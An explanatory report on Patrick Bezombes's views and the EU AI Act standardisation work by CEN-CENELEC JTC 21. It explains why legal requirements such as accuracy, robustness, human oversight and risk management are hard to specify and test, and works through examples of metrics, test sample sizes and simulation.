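# Patrick Bezombes on why AI trustworthiness and risk are hard to standardise

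## Who Patrick Bezombes is and what AI Act standards must do

Patrick Bezombes is a French engineer and retired general officer who chaired France's national standards committee on artificial intelligence (AI). He was also vice-chair of JTC 21, the European committee that writes the technical standards for the EU's AI Act of 2024. His talks between 2019 and 2024 point to one underlying difficulty, which is that the law requires AI systems to have properties, such as robustness and transparency, that nobody yet knows how to specify, measure and agree on in full. He does not seem to have published the argument in that form. He probably came closest with the question "How to specify and assess?" on a slide from February 2021, and readers have to piece together the rest from other slides and a few short quotations.

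A technical standard is a document in which a committee of experts sets out an agreed way to make, test or manage something. Companies can usually choose whether to follow it. The AI Act gives unusual weight to harmonised standards, which are European standards that the European Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one gains a legal advantage, so it matters whether JTC 21 can write such standards and how precise they are.

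### Career and posts

In slides from October 2019, Bezombes described himself as an engineer with degrees in automation and in perception systems and robotics. In the military, he worked on procurement and technical policy for sensors. He also wrote the French military doctrine for the use of AI and, by his own account, played a key part in promoting an ethics committee for the armed forces. By 2019 he was a consultant who supported the French administration on AI and argued for a national and European strategy on AI standards.

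By then he already chaired the AI committee of AFNOR, the French standards association, and headed the French delegation to SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI. He was also co-convenor of the AI Focus Group of CEN and CENELEC, which, with ETSI, are the three standards bodies the EU recognises. The Focus Group delivered its final report in September 2020, and a permanent committee, JTC 21, took over from it. *CEN and CENELEC launched a new Joint TC on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) announced the new committee in March 2021, though Bezombes later dated its creation to May of that year and the Commission dates it to June. Bezombes became vice-chair under Sebastian Hallensleben. By February 2024 he was also convenor of the committee's strategic advisory group, according to a presentation by its management, CEN-CENELEC's *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request*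 (2024).

Much of his early drafting concerned vocabulary. For SC 42 he worked on definitions of autonomy, automation and controllability, and on the concept of oversight. At AFNOR he edited, and was the main contributor to, the first version of a standard on how organisations govern ethics, for which he wrote a definition of "operationalised ethics". He had therefore worked on definitions himself before he complained about mismatched terminology.

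It is unclear which posts he holds now. *European AI standardization and the AI Act*, a presentation by two consultants at the Danish standards body, named him as vice-chair on 2 May 2024 (Hilding and Fischer, 2024), and no later public source seems to confirm that he still held the role. Lauriane Aufrant, of the French research institute Inria, headed the French delegation to JTC 21 in March 2024, according to ERCIM News' *ERCIM webinar on AI standardization*. Bezombes's own delegation was the one to SC 42, so her position reveals little about his. Hallensleben was still chair in July 2026, when he spoke at a conference in Shanghai (CEN-CENELEC, 2026).

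### How a legal requirement becomes a harmonised standard

The AI Act bans some uses of AI outright. Its strictest product requirements fall on high-risk AI systems, meaning those in a use or product that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment or medical devices. These essential requirements describe the results a system must achieve in general terms, without technical detail. The generality is deliberate. Under the EU's usual approach to product law, as the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, describes it, political decisions stay with the EU institutions and the standards bodies take only technical ones. Amirifar and Collot, who work for CEN and CENELEC, acknowledge in *Bridging legislation and innovation* that the provisions "often lack specificity". For instance, a provider must have a risk management system, but the Act does not define its scope or methods.

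The Commission sets the work in motion with a standardisation request, its formal order to the European standards bodies. JTC 21 had a draft by October 2022. The final request followed in May 2023, about a year before the EU adopted the Act, so the committee did its early drafting while legislators were still negotiating the text. The European Commission lists ten subjects:

1. risk management systems
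2. governance and quality of datasets
3. record keeping, through logging built into the system
4. transparency and information for users
5. human oversight
6. accuracy
7. robustness
8. cybersecurity
9. quality management systems for providers, including monitoring once a product is on the market
10. conformity assessment, which is the check, by the provider or an outside body, that a system meets the requirements

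Some of these, such as risk management and quality management, mainly concern how a company organises its work. Accuracy and robustness are properties of the AI system, so a standard for them must address what the system does. Fairness, which Bezombes had put on his list of open issues in 2021, is not a separate subject. In February 2024, the CEN-CENELEC presentation listed two more items expected in a revised request, sustainability and generative AI.

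JTC 21 then has to produce the standards. Its experts come from industry, public bodies, universities and civil society, and join through their national standards organisations. In France that means AFNOR, whose AI committee is the point of contact with JTC 21. JTC 21 can build on existing work, since SC 42 had completed or launched more than 35 AI standards by late 2022. According to Bezombes (2022), in *European standardization in support of the European Artificial Intelligence regulation*, the general principle was to use ISO and IEC standards as much as possible, as long as they fit the requirements. Where they do not fit, JTC 21 adapts them or writes its own. His reasons for a European text included EU values, the Act's timetable and a scope of risk that covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety.

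An existing standard saves time only if its aims are close enough to the law's. In the same talk, Bezombes listed ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, among those that JTC 21 was considering for harmonisation. The European Commission has since found that the goals and definitions of 42001 do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, and it has asked for a new standard.

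Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as counsellors and observers but do not draft. After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act. If the standard accurately reflects the legal provisions, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, and an annex maps the legal requirements to the standard's clauses.

A product that follows a standard cited in the Official Journal benefits from a presumption of conformity. Authorities must presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers, and they bear the burden of proving otherwise. The presumption does not extend to other requirements. For example, if recruitment software follows a cited standard on logging but none on accuracy, the presumption applies only to its logging.

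Marion Ho-Dac, a legal scholar at the Université d'Artois, discussed the draft Act in *Bulletin No 120* (2023) of AfIA, the French association for AI. She calls the effect of such standards "quasi-regulatory", although a provider that follows one keeps its legal responsibility. She also reports a constitutional objection that the standards carry legal weight but do not come from an open democratic process, and that readers normally have to pay for them. The objection seems stronger for AI than for most products, because a committee's decision about what counts as fair treatment or adequate human oversight is hard to describe as purely technical.

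### When no harmonised standard exists

Harmonised standards are voluntary, and Ho-Dac describes them as one technical means of complying with the law. The lack of a standard therefore does not suspend a legal duty that already applies. A provider must still meet the essential requirements and show that it has done so, without the presumption of conformity. It must decide what a general requirement means for its product, choose methods and tests it can defend, and keep the evidence. An authority may disagree with any of those choices.

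The provider can draw on international standards or published research, and this is often sensible, but it does not shift the burden of proof. According to the JRC, the Commission's in-house research centre, the presumption of conformity comes from standards that the Commission has assessed and that have been published in the Official Journal. As a fallback, the Commission may develop its own common specifications. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests using them for safety and fundamental-rights concerns that the harmonised standards leave out.

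This affects providers in practice because the standards are late. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, according to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The Commission's review comes after that.

### The record of his views

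There is little public evidence of what Bezombes thinks. It consists mainly of slides from five talks, one of which he shared with colleagues, and a French roadmap on which he commented. The slides give headings with a few words beneath each, usually without an argument, and don't include what he said to explain them. No recording or long interview in French or English appears to be public, nor does any statement from 2025 or 2026. The French AI news site ActuIA has a page on him, *Patrick Bezombes*, with two articles, from 2021 and 2022. The 2021 article is about a paper on "digital territoriality" that members of AFNOR's AI and cybersecurity committees wrote together. That paper has little to do with trustworthiness.

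In October 2019 Bezombes gave a short talk for StandICT, an EU-funded programme that pays for European experts to take part in standards work. He said that people see standardisation as long-term, uncertain and demanding in money and staff, and that he would not have taken part without the programme's support. His account is reasonable evidence that cost keeps some experts away, since travel and accommodation were a continuing problem even for the chair of a national committee. It is not neutral evidence on the value of such funding, because he was praising a programme that had supported him.

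The second talk matters most to the argument about specification and measurement. Bezombes gave it on 8 February 2021, at a conference that the European standards bodies held with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A slide in *AI and Cybersecurity* (Bezombes, 2021) listed key issues for AI standardisation: the robustness of neural networks, explainability ("R&D still needed"), the encoding of fairness and ethics, and the certification of safety-critical systems that operate in open environments. The question "How to specify and assess?" comes just after the entry on fairness and ethics, and he may have meant it for that entry alone, though the other entries raise much the same problem. The Commission had not yet proposed the AI Act, so he was describing the state of the field rather than criticising a legal text.

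His slides of 20 October 2022 are fuller. He gave the talk in Paris, at a conference on occupational safety and health. EUROGIP's *AI and OHS* (2022) puts the audience at about 130 specialists from 15 countries. Most of the talk explains the legal framework, but on two slides Bezombes comes closer to diagnosing the problems. On one, he found a proliferation of horizontal standards (meant for AI in every sector) and sectoral ones (for a single field, such as cars) "without terminology and concepts alignment". On the other, he listed challenges, including being ready in time for the Act, the competence of the bodies that test and certify AI, and the participation of consumer groups, trade unions and small firms.

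Another talk followed in May 2023, the month of the formal standardisation request. The last, on 5 February 2024 at an ETSI conference on AI, was the joint presentation by JTC 21's management. The slides name Hallensleben, Bezombes and the committee's secretary, Kim Skov Hilding, but don't show who was responsible for which point, so they are good evidence of the leadership's position but weaker evidence of Bezombes's own.

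The AFNOR roadmap is the association's document rather than Bezombes's own, although he chaired the committee. According to AFNOR's *IA* (2025), the French state gave the association the mandate in May 2021 as part of a programme to secure and certify AI systems. ActuIA reported in April 2022 that 260 French organisations and experts had taken part in the consultation behind the roadmap and that the government had committed €1.2 million. In his quoted remarks, Bezombes said start-ups and small companies "must make their voices heard" because the choices would directly affect their business.

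The roadmap has six lines of work: trust, governance and management, human oversight and incident reporting, the skills of certification bodies, digital tools such as simulation, and easier access to standards. Under trust, AFNOR prioritised security, safety, explainability, robustness, transparency and fairness. For each, it planned a definition, a description of the concept, technical requirements, and metrics with associated controls. This plan restates the question on the February 2021 slide in a more orderly way, starting with the definition.

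## Turning a legal requirement into a technical specification

Before anyone can test whether an AI system meets a legal requirement, somebody has to decide what property the system must have and under what conditions, how to measure it, what result is good enough, and what counts as passing overall. The AI Act names the properties but leaves most of the other decisions open.

### What Articles 9, 14 and 15 leave open

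Article 9 requires a provider to manage risk throughout the system's life by identifying the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluating them and taking suitable measures. The European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024) quotes the article's further requirement that the provider test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. The provider must therefore set the metrics and thresholds before testing, but Article 9 does not specify either.

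Article 14 requires that high-risk systems can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. Suppose recruitment software makes 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and the recruiter who reviews them overturns four of the 10. The review has corrected some errors, but Article 14 gives no figure for deciding whether the oversight was effective. Whether it was may also depend on the recruiter's training and the time available for each application.

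Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Engineers can nearly always make a system slightly more resilient, so they cannot tell from that phrase when to stop. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Vagueness* that the Act itself acknowledges the lack of benchmarks and measurement methods.

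The table lists the choices that remain for each requirement. Apart from the definition of risk, the measures are only examples.

| | Risk management | Human oversight | Accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Which harms count | What a person must be able to notice, stop or change | Which errors matter | Which aspect of performance must stay stable |
| Conditions | Intended use and foreseeable misuse | Workload, training and time per case | The mix of cases the system will meet | The faults, changes or attacks it must withstand |
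| Measure | Probability and severity of harm | Share of wrong outputs the person catches | Recall, precision or another score | Loss of performance after a change |
| Threshold | Highest acceptable remaining risk | Lowest acceptable share | Lowest acceptable score | Largest acceptable loss |
| Rule for passing | Whether one unacceptable risk is enough to fail | How many reviewers and cases the test needs | Whether every group of people must reach the score | Whether the system must pass every test or only do well on average |

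### Why accuracy needs a choice of measure

Suppose a system screens 10,000 cases for a disease, fault or fraud, and 100 of them are positive. A system that never raises an alarm is right about the 9,900 negative cases, so it is 99% accurate even though it finds none of the positive ones. A system that finds 90 of the positive cases and raises 300 false alarms is right 9,690 times, so it is 96.9% accurate. If a standard required 98% accuracy, the first system would pass and the second would fail.

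Recall and precision show the difference between the two systems. Recall is the share of positive cases that a system finds, which is zero for the silent system and 90% for the useful one. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. The useful system raises 390 alarms, of which 90 are correct, so its precision is about 23%. That may be acceptable if an alarm leads to a cheap second scan, but much less so if it leads to an accusation of fraud.

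Preferring one system to the other also involves a judgement about harm. The useful system avoids 90 missed cases but adds 300 false alarms, so it is better only if a missed case is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio cannot be derived from statistics because it depends on what happens to the people concerned.

Operating conditions also matter. If 1,000 of the 10,000 cases were positive, and the unchanged system found the same share of them and wrongly flagged the same share of the negative cases, its precision would rise from 23% to about 77%. A minimum precision therefore means little unless the standard also fixes the mix of positive and negative cases in the test.

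Tamponi and colleagues give two uses that call for different measures. For a filter that selects safe videos for children, they favour precision, since it is better to exclude some harmless videos than to show a harmful one. For a system that detects shoplifters, they suggest a shop might favour recall and tolerate false alerts. A customer wrongly stopped by guards might disagree, so the choice of measure depends on whose interests count as well as on the use.

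Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) wrote in *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* that machine learning systems cannot reach 100% in both precision and recall and have to trade one against the other. That seems too strong for very easy tasks but fair for most real ones. The report was written for ENISA and officially represents the agency's views, so it is weaker evidence of what Bezombes thinks than his own slides.

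*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), says it may not be possible to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. Standards should instead require providers to show that the metrics and thresholds they choose are appropriate and effective. The JRC takes a similar approach to human oversight, where the options range from interface design to training. A general standard probably can't do more than this, but it means the assessor must judge whether the provider has justified its choices as well as whether the system meets the threshold.

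### What it means for a system to be robust

Robustness is harder to specify than accuracy because experts do not agree on what it means. Tamponi and colleagues quote an international technical report on neural networks, adopted by the EU, that defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances. No test can cover every circumstance. A common alternative definition is that small changes in the input should cause only small changes in the output, but this does not specify which changes count as small or which outputs matter.

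Their own proposal separates "robustness of what" from "robustness to what". A provider would first choose the aspect of performance that has to stay stable, such as recall, and measure it under normal conditions. It would then list the disturbances the system is likely to meet, given its use, data and type of model. For example, deliberate manipulation of inputs is a serious concern for self-driving cars but may not matter to an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus. Finally, the provider would decide how much loss of performance is tolerable.

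They compare two published studies of medical image classifiers that use the same general type of neural network. In one, researchers subjected a kidney cancer classifier to six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both teams used the same score to measure how well the system separated positive from negative cases before and after the change. But "robust" meant resisting attacks in the kidney cancer study and performing well on a new patient population in the tuberculosis study.

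The comparison shows that the word alone does not determine a test. It is weaker evidence that a general standard cannot work, because the researchers had different aims and a standard could require both tests for medical images. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that standards can be both generic and as prescriptive as the JRC wants. But they say the standardisation request sets a lower minimum, which is a range of technical options with guidance on how to apply them. A committee could probably write that without knowing every use in advance.

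They also propose a regularly updated repository of recommended tests, to which providers could add new methods. This would help the recommendations keep up as methods go out of date, but it would have limited legal value because, as the JRC notes, documents that contain only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity.

### Common concepts and sectoral levels

Bezombes's answer was to divide the work between horizontal and sectoral standards. In his October 2022 talk, he gave explainability as the example. The concept is the same in every domain, he wrote, but the "level" of explainability depends on the domain and context. The slide doesn't elaborate, but he may have had in mind differences like those between medicine and banking. A doctor may need to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis, while a rejected loan applicant may need a reason in plain words.

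On another slide, he assigned the horizontal layer terminology, concepts, a risk management framework and frameworks for technical requirements, including metrics and controls. The sectoral layer would cover the operating domain, its specific risks, requirements for AI systems and conformity assessment schemes. In terms of the table above, horizontal standards would define the property and offer ways to measure it, and sectoral standards would set the conditions and probably the threshold and the rule for passing.

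AFNOR's plan for the trustworthiness characteristics, which ActuIA reported, fits mainly into the horizontal layer. Each of its metrics would still need a level to meet. Bezombes's phrase "trustworthiness application profiles" seems to describe how a committee could set that level. In standards work, a profile is generally a document that selects options and values from a broader standard for a particular use. A profile for recruitment software might set a minimum recall and specify the groups of applicants for which the provider must report recall.

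JTC 21's leadership presented similar principles in February 2024. According to CEN-CENELEC, sectoral standards should build on horizontal ones, add only what is specific to a sector or technology, and align with the terminology of their own sector's legislation. These aims conflict when the sector's law and the horizontal standard use a word differently.

A bigger weakness is that the division of labour works only if there is a sectoral committee to do its half. Bezombes's 2022 slide listed several standards groups for aircraft and cars, and mentioned health. It listed none for recruitment or education, where the risks the Act addresses are mainly to people's rights. In fields like these, each provider may well have to set the level itself.

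Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, also seems to have seen a gap. In May 2025, he described an effort at Resaro, an AI assurance company, to build industry coalitions that would develop quality metrics for specific uses (Hallensleben, 2025). One question he wanted them to answer was when an AI product is "good enough" to go live.

### The draft trustworthiness standards

JTC 21's main attempt to specify these properties is a series of drafts called the AI trustworthiness framework, or prEN 18229 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). It covers logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, which are five of the ten subjects in the standardisation request. In May 2025 the plan was to treat accuracy and robustness together. In *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German standards body DIN said the project would provide high-level horizontal requirements and "a method to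 contextualize those" for particular stakeholders, domains or applications. This is close to what Bezombes had proposed, though nothing shows that it came from him.

The committee has since split the series further. Part 1, on logging, went out to national members for comment in May 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) lists transparency and human oversight as Parts 2 and 3. Accuracy and robustness are now Parts 4 and 5, and DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both projects.

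Part 4's abstract describes it as "not specific to any particular sector", so it probably won't set accuracy levels for particular uses. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists Bezombes as a convenor but does not describe his contribution.

By October 2026, only the standard on quality management systems, which covers how a provider organises its work, had come out, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). This may be because committees find procedures easier to specify than properties of AI systems, but a shortage of experts or disagreement among them could also explain it.

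### Overlapping requirements and mismatched words

Even a well-specified requirement can conflict with other requirements. In February 2021 Bezombes warned that work on AI standards was fragmented, with a trend towards "proliferation and overlapping". The overlaps involve quality, safety, cybersecurity and privacy, and the ENISA report he co-wrote gives several examples. Checks on training data improve quality and also help protect against poisoning, in which an attacker alters the data to change how a system behaves. Logs help people oversee a system and detect attacks, but they may contain sensitive data that need protection. Making a system more transparent may also weaken its cybersecurity.

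If separate committees specify these requirements, a provider may face two robustness tests or conflicting instructions. Bezombes and colleagues called it "inefficient and even counterproductive" for cybersecurity experts and AI experts to write separate robustness standards, and recommended a unified approach.

Differences in terminology make such duplication hard to notice. The same report notes that a standard on software quality would refer to data manipulation, while AI security specialists talk about data poisoning. Poisoning is a form of manipulation, so the existing measures may already help, but a reader who searches for "poisoning" would not find them. Shared terminology, which Bezombes listed among the challenges in 2022, would solve such problems with fairly little effort.

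It would not solve all of them. JTC 21 has based its terminology on ISO and IEC standards, whose definitions do not always match the Act's. The most important difference is in the definition of "risk".

### Whose risk the standard manages

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The European Commission says this matches other EU product law but differs from definitions of risk as the effect of uncertainty on an expected result. That effect can be good or bad, and in management standards the expected result is usually an organisation's.

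Suppose recruitment software wrongly rejects older applicants. A company that manages risks to its own objectives might rate the problem as minor if few applicants are likely to find out and sue, and might weigh it against the money the software saves. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants counts whether or not it costs the company anything.

ISO/IEC 23894, the international standard on AI risk management, takes the organisational approach. It allows a company to include protecting the public among its objectives but does not require it to. According to the Commission's presentation, 23894 also offers mostly guidance, with few requirements, and does not cover everything the Act demands. In October 2022 Bezombes had listed 23894 among the standards that JTC 21 was considering for harmonisation, along with a European catalogue of AI risks. The committee later wrote its own risk management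 standard.

That draft, prEN 18228, went out for comment in May 2026. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and explicitly excludes risks that organisations face. Damage to property or the environment counts when it can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider first sets criteria for acceptable risk. It then identifies hazards in both intended use and foreseeable misuse, estimates and evaluates the risks, reduces them, tests the system, and judges whether the remaining risk meets the criteria. After release, the provider keeps collecting information and acts on what it finds.

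This fixes the mismatch over whose risk matters but leaves open how much risk is too much. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two companies with similar recruitment software could therefore follow the same procedure and accept different rates of wrongful rejection. An annex discusses how to set criteria for interference with fundamental rights, where severity has no obvious unit, but it is informative, so providers do not have to follow it.

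### Whether the vagueness is a fault

The Act is deliberately worded in general terms, like other laws in a family of 26 that covers subjects such as machinery, toys and medical devices. There is a strong case for leaving the detail to standards in AI, because a recall figure that suits cancer screening would make no sense for recruitment, and legislators would struggle to revise hundreds of such figures as methods improve. On this view, Article 15 should not be criticised for containing no threshold, because setting thresholds is the job of standards.

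The accuracy example supports the critics who object to technical committees making value judgements. A committee that sets a minimum recall or precision also takes a position on how many false accusations are acceptable for each fraud detected.

The Commission's own guide to EU product rules gives the critics some further support. It states, in a passage quoted in the European Commission presentation, that legislation "has to set the levels of public protection objectives". The Act requires only an "appropriate" level, which leaves much of that decision to JTC 21. In prEN 18228, the committee in turn leaves it to the provider. This way, the committee avoids a judgement it has little authority to make, but the company that profits from the product now makes it first, and the authorities can challenge it later.

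Greater openness would help people outside the committee see and contest these choices. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how AI standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The question of who should set the levels would still remain. There is a good case for the legislators or the Commission to set at least a minimum for the uses that affect rights most, and to leave the committee to work out how to measure it.

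## Measuring whether a system meets the specification

After a committee or provider chooses a measure and a threshold, somebody has to test the system and decide how far to trust the result. Most of the issues on Bezombes's February 2021 slide concern this step. People who test AI systems described similar problems around the same time.

### The open issues of 2021

Bezombes began with the robustness of neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples. Changing a few pixels, too slightly for most people to notice, can make one misread an image. Guillaume Avrin, then head of AI evaluation at the LNE, France's national testing laboratory, told ActuIA in about 2021 that the systems he tested coped badly with changes in the weather, rare events and sensor faults. He had a good basis for this view, as the LNE had carried out more than 950 evaluations since 2008, although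 it was also launching a certification service. He said that training on altered images helps with difficult cases that could occur naturally, but that protection against deliberate attacks seemed to depend mainly on other measures, such as cybersecurity.

Bezombes wrote that research on explainability was still needed. An explanation can satisfy a user without reflecting how the system reached its output, so user satisfaction alone is a poor test. Avrin said that testers lacked the reference points and tools to assess explainability objectively. Bezombes also noted that it was important to start pre-standardisation work, meaning research done before a committee drafts a standard. For explainability, that could mean comparing several candidate tests to see which give consistent results.

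Fairness is difficult to assess partly because reasonable measures can conflict. If 50 of 100 younger applicants and 30 of 100 older ones are qualified for a job, software that selects exactly those 80 people treats all qualified applicants alike. But it selects 50% of the younger applicants and 30% of the older ones, so it would fail a test that required equal selection rates. Bezombes added "regional characteristics" a line later, perhaps because ideas of fairness differ between countries, but he doesn't elaborate on the slide.

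The last issue was how to certify safety-critical systems that operate in open environments. Engineers can control the lighting and know which objects will appear in a closed environment, such as a fenced-off robot cell in a factory, but not on a public road. Avrin compared the 30 minutes of a human driving test with the several thousand kilometres that a self-driving car must cover before approval. He thought the main difficulty was choosing which conditions to vary, and in what steps, rather than being unable to follow the system's internal reasoning.

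### Testing by simulation

Bezombes proposed using simulation to design, validate and certify AI systems, and even to investigate accidents. The simulation would use a digital twin, which is a software copy of the AI system, and a model of the environment the system operates in.

A tester might create a scene in which a child steps out from behind a parked van at dusk, run the twin of a self-driving car through it and record whether the twin brakes in time. The tester then repeats the scene with only rain added. If the twin now brakes too late, rain is the likely cause. Nobody could safely stage this hundreds of times on a real road. ActuIA reported that AFNOR's roadmap also listed high repeatability as an advantage of simulation, and that AFNOR expected simulation to help people understand and explain a system's behaviour.

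Bezombes raised the main problem himself when he wrote "certification of the digital twins?" beside the digital twin and asked whether the models of the environment would need specification and certification too. A twin that leaves out a short camera delay may brake in time when the real car would not. If the environment model makes rain look too faint, the system may pass a test it would fail outdoors.

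Engineers can check a simulator by running some scenes both in software and on a test track. If the results match, there is some reason to trust the simulator on similar scenes. This check helps least with rare and dangerous events, which are the strongest reason to use simulation and the hardest to reproduce on a track.

The LNE responded by combining several kinds of test. In *Evaluation and certification for safer artificial intelligence* (2022), Delaborde, a research engineer at the laboratory, described a facility with three stages: software alone, then a real camera or robot connected to a simulation, and finally a realistic physical environment. The software stage covers the most situations, and the physical stage is the most realistic. Delaborde listed the trade-off between coverage and realism, and how to set acceptable minimum levels of performance, among the problems not yet fully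 solved.

AFNOR had planned standards for qualifying simulations. In April 2025 its lines of work still included digital tools and simulation with synthetic data, according to slides from ATEE (2025), a French energy association.

### Why AI tests are hard to repeat

A standard test should give consistent results in different laboratories. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain why this is difficult for AI. Many systems involve chance, so the same model can give different outputs for the same input. Engineers can largely prevent this by fixing the random seed (the number that starts the random process), the hardware and the software versions. But a live service runs on many machines under changing loads, so results from the fixed setup may not describe it well.

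Results depend on the test data as well as the mix of cases. The assessor's data should be separate from the developer's, since a system may do well on examples it has already seen. This is not always practical. Avrin said that for a very rare disease, the developer may hold almost all the existing data. An assessor would then have to use records the developer had kept out of training, and could add noise or other disturbances to them.

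A test result strictly applies only to the version and conditions that the laboratory tested, but after release developers update the model and its conditions of use change. Repeating every test after every update could be too expensive, so Bisconti and Galisai want standards to separate what a provider can monitor continuously from what needs periodic testing, and to define which changes require a new assessment.

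They also propose a less strict idea of reproducibility, "stability of measured properties under controlled variation". Two laboratories could obtain different outputs, as long as their measurements of accuracy, for example, fell within an agreed range. This seems sensible, although a committee would still have to decide how wide to make the range.

### How many tests are enough

Chance affects the result even if the system never changes. Consider a system that passes 190 of 200 tests, where the standard requires a success rate of 95%. It has met the threshold exactly. The usual formula for the margin of error, at a confidence level that also happens to be 95%, gives

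1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 200) ≈ 0.03,

or about 3 percentage points either way. The system's true success rate could therefore plausibly be as low as 92% or as high as 98%. The margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of tests, so narrowing it to 1 point takes about 1,800 tests.

If a system's true rate is exactly at the 95% threshold and each laboratory draws its own 200 cases, the system has about a 58% chance of passing at each one. Two laboratories would therefore disagree nearly half the time, even if neither made a mistake. A standard can reduce such disagreements by requiring more tests. It should also state whether the score itself must reach the threshold or whether the lower end of its uncertainty range must. Under the second rule, a system that passed 190 of 200 tests would fail.

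More tests help only if they resemble real use. A camera system might succeed in 98% of daytime cases and 80% of night-time ones. If a tenth of the test cases are at night, it will score about 96%. If 40% of cases in real use are at night, its true success rate is about 91%. Running 1,800 tests with the same share at night would make the laboratory's 96% estimate more precise, but no closer to 91%.

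Safety-critical systems need far more evidence because serious failures should be very rare. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases, a laboratory needs about 3,000 representative tests without a failure. The need for so many tests is another reason why simulation is attractive, but it also makes errors in the simulator matter more.

### Who is competent to assess, and what they certify

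In 2021 Bezombes wrote that certification needed "highly-competent EU third parties", comparable to ENISA, and he returned to the competence of testing and certification bodies in 2022. His concern seems justified, because a laboratory could count 190 passes correctly and still fail to notice that nearly all its images were taken in daylight. An assessor has to understand statistics, machine learning and the field in which people will use the system. In its roadmap, AFNOR expected certification bodies to recruit and train staff and to get suitable methods and tools. Even the LNE had only about 15 in-house AI engineers and PhDs at the time of Avrin's interview.

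The skills an assessor needs also depend on what the certificate covers. Bezombes's slide concerned certification schemes for AI systems, which are products, but a scheme can instead certify a company's management system. Delaborde explained this difference at the October 2022 conference where Bezombes also spoke. Product certification tests what the AI does, while process certification examines how a company designs, develops, evaluates and maintains it. She also mentioned certifying the competence of the people involved.

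The LNE offered process certification and stated that it did not certify the product. Delaborde said that differences between sectors, the cost of testing and the available test methods might be obstacles to product certification. A process certificate is still useful, because a company with good procedures is more likely to find and correct faults. For recruitment software, it might show that the company regularly checks for bias, but it would not show how many qualified applicants the software rejects.

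By 2026, standards for checking management systems were further ahead than those for assessing AI systems themselves. Portail Qualité lists ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, which sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. In July 2026, the international guidance on assessment schemes for AI systems and JTC 21's conformity assessment framework were both still in development. The Commission published the reference to EN 18286, a quality management standard, in the Official Journal in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). EN 18286 does not cover product performance.

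### How far test methods had come by 2026

SC 42 has made progress on Bezombes's list. By July 2026, Portail Qualité listed published SC 42 documents on the robustness of neural networks, approaches to explainability and the treatment of unwanted bias. The committee was still developing its series on functional safety, which is probably closest to his concern about safety-critical systems, and a series on testing AI.

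JTC 21's draft on computer vision, prEN 18281, is a good case for judging the state of test methods, because researchers have measured image recognition for many years. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defines about 40 evaluation methods and matches them to tasks such as detecting objects, tracking them through a video and generating images. It rejects a single metric for all these tasks. StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence* names Bezombes among the experts involved but does not describe his role.

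Much of its value comes from settling details that could otherwise make results impossible to compare. For example, a system that detects pedestrians draws a box around each one, and the tester compares that box with the correct one. A common measure of overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The tester then chooses how much overlap counts as a match, typically 0.5.

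The draft defines detection accuracy as matches divided by the sum of matches, missed objects and false detections. Suppose a system predicts 100 boxes for 100 pedestrians, of which 80 have an overlap above 0.7, 15 fall between 0.5 and 0.7, and five are below 0.5. With a minimum overlap of 0.5, accuracy is 95 / (95 + 5 + 5), or about 90%. With a minimum of 0.7, accuracy for the same system is 80 / (80 + 20 + 20), or about 67%. The draft therefore indicates which details testers need to report alongside a score.

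Under the draft, the computation of every quantitative metric "shall be fully reproducible", while test data "should" be statistically representative of real conditions. In a European standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. However, a later clause sets requirements for technical resources and covers the size and diversity of test data. The draft also describes its accuracy measures as "point-in-time measurements" that do not, on their own, guarantee stable performance elsewhere.

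The draft that went out for comment in March 2026 was still rough. One passage refers to "X key types of errors", apparently because nobody had filled in the number, and a reference to the robustness standard points to what is now the part on transparency. CEN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives March 2027 as the planned publication date. Even in a mature field, the committee was still working out how to measure accuracy five years after Bezombes's talk.

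### Procedures now, thresholds later

Bisconti and Galisai accept most of these difficulties but argue that standards are still possible and necessary. A general standard could already specify how to document data, run tests, report uncertainty and keep logs. Sectoral standards would then add the thresholds, a division similar to the one Bezombes favoured in 2022. Providers could also supply a ready-made test environment so that an outside laboratory could repeat their tests.

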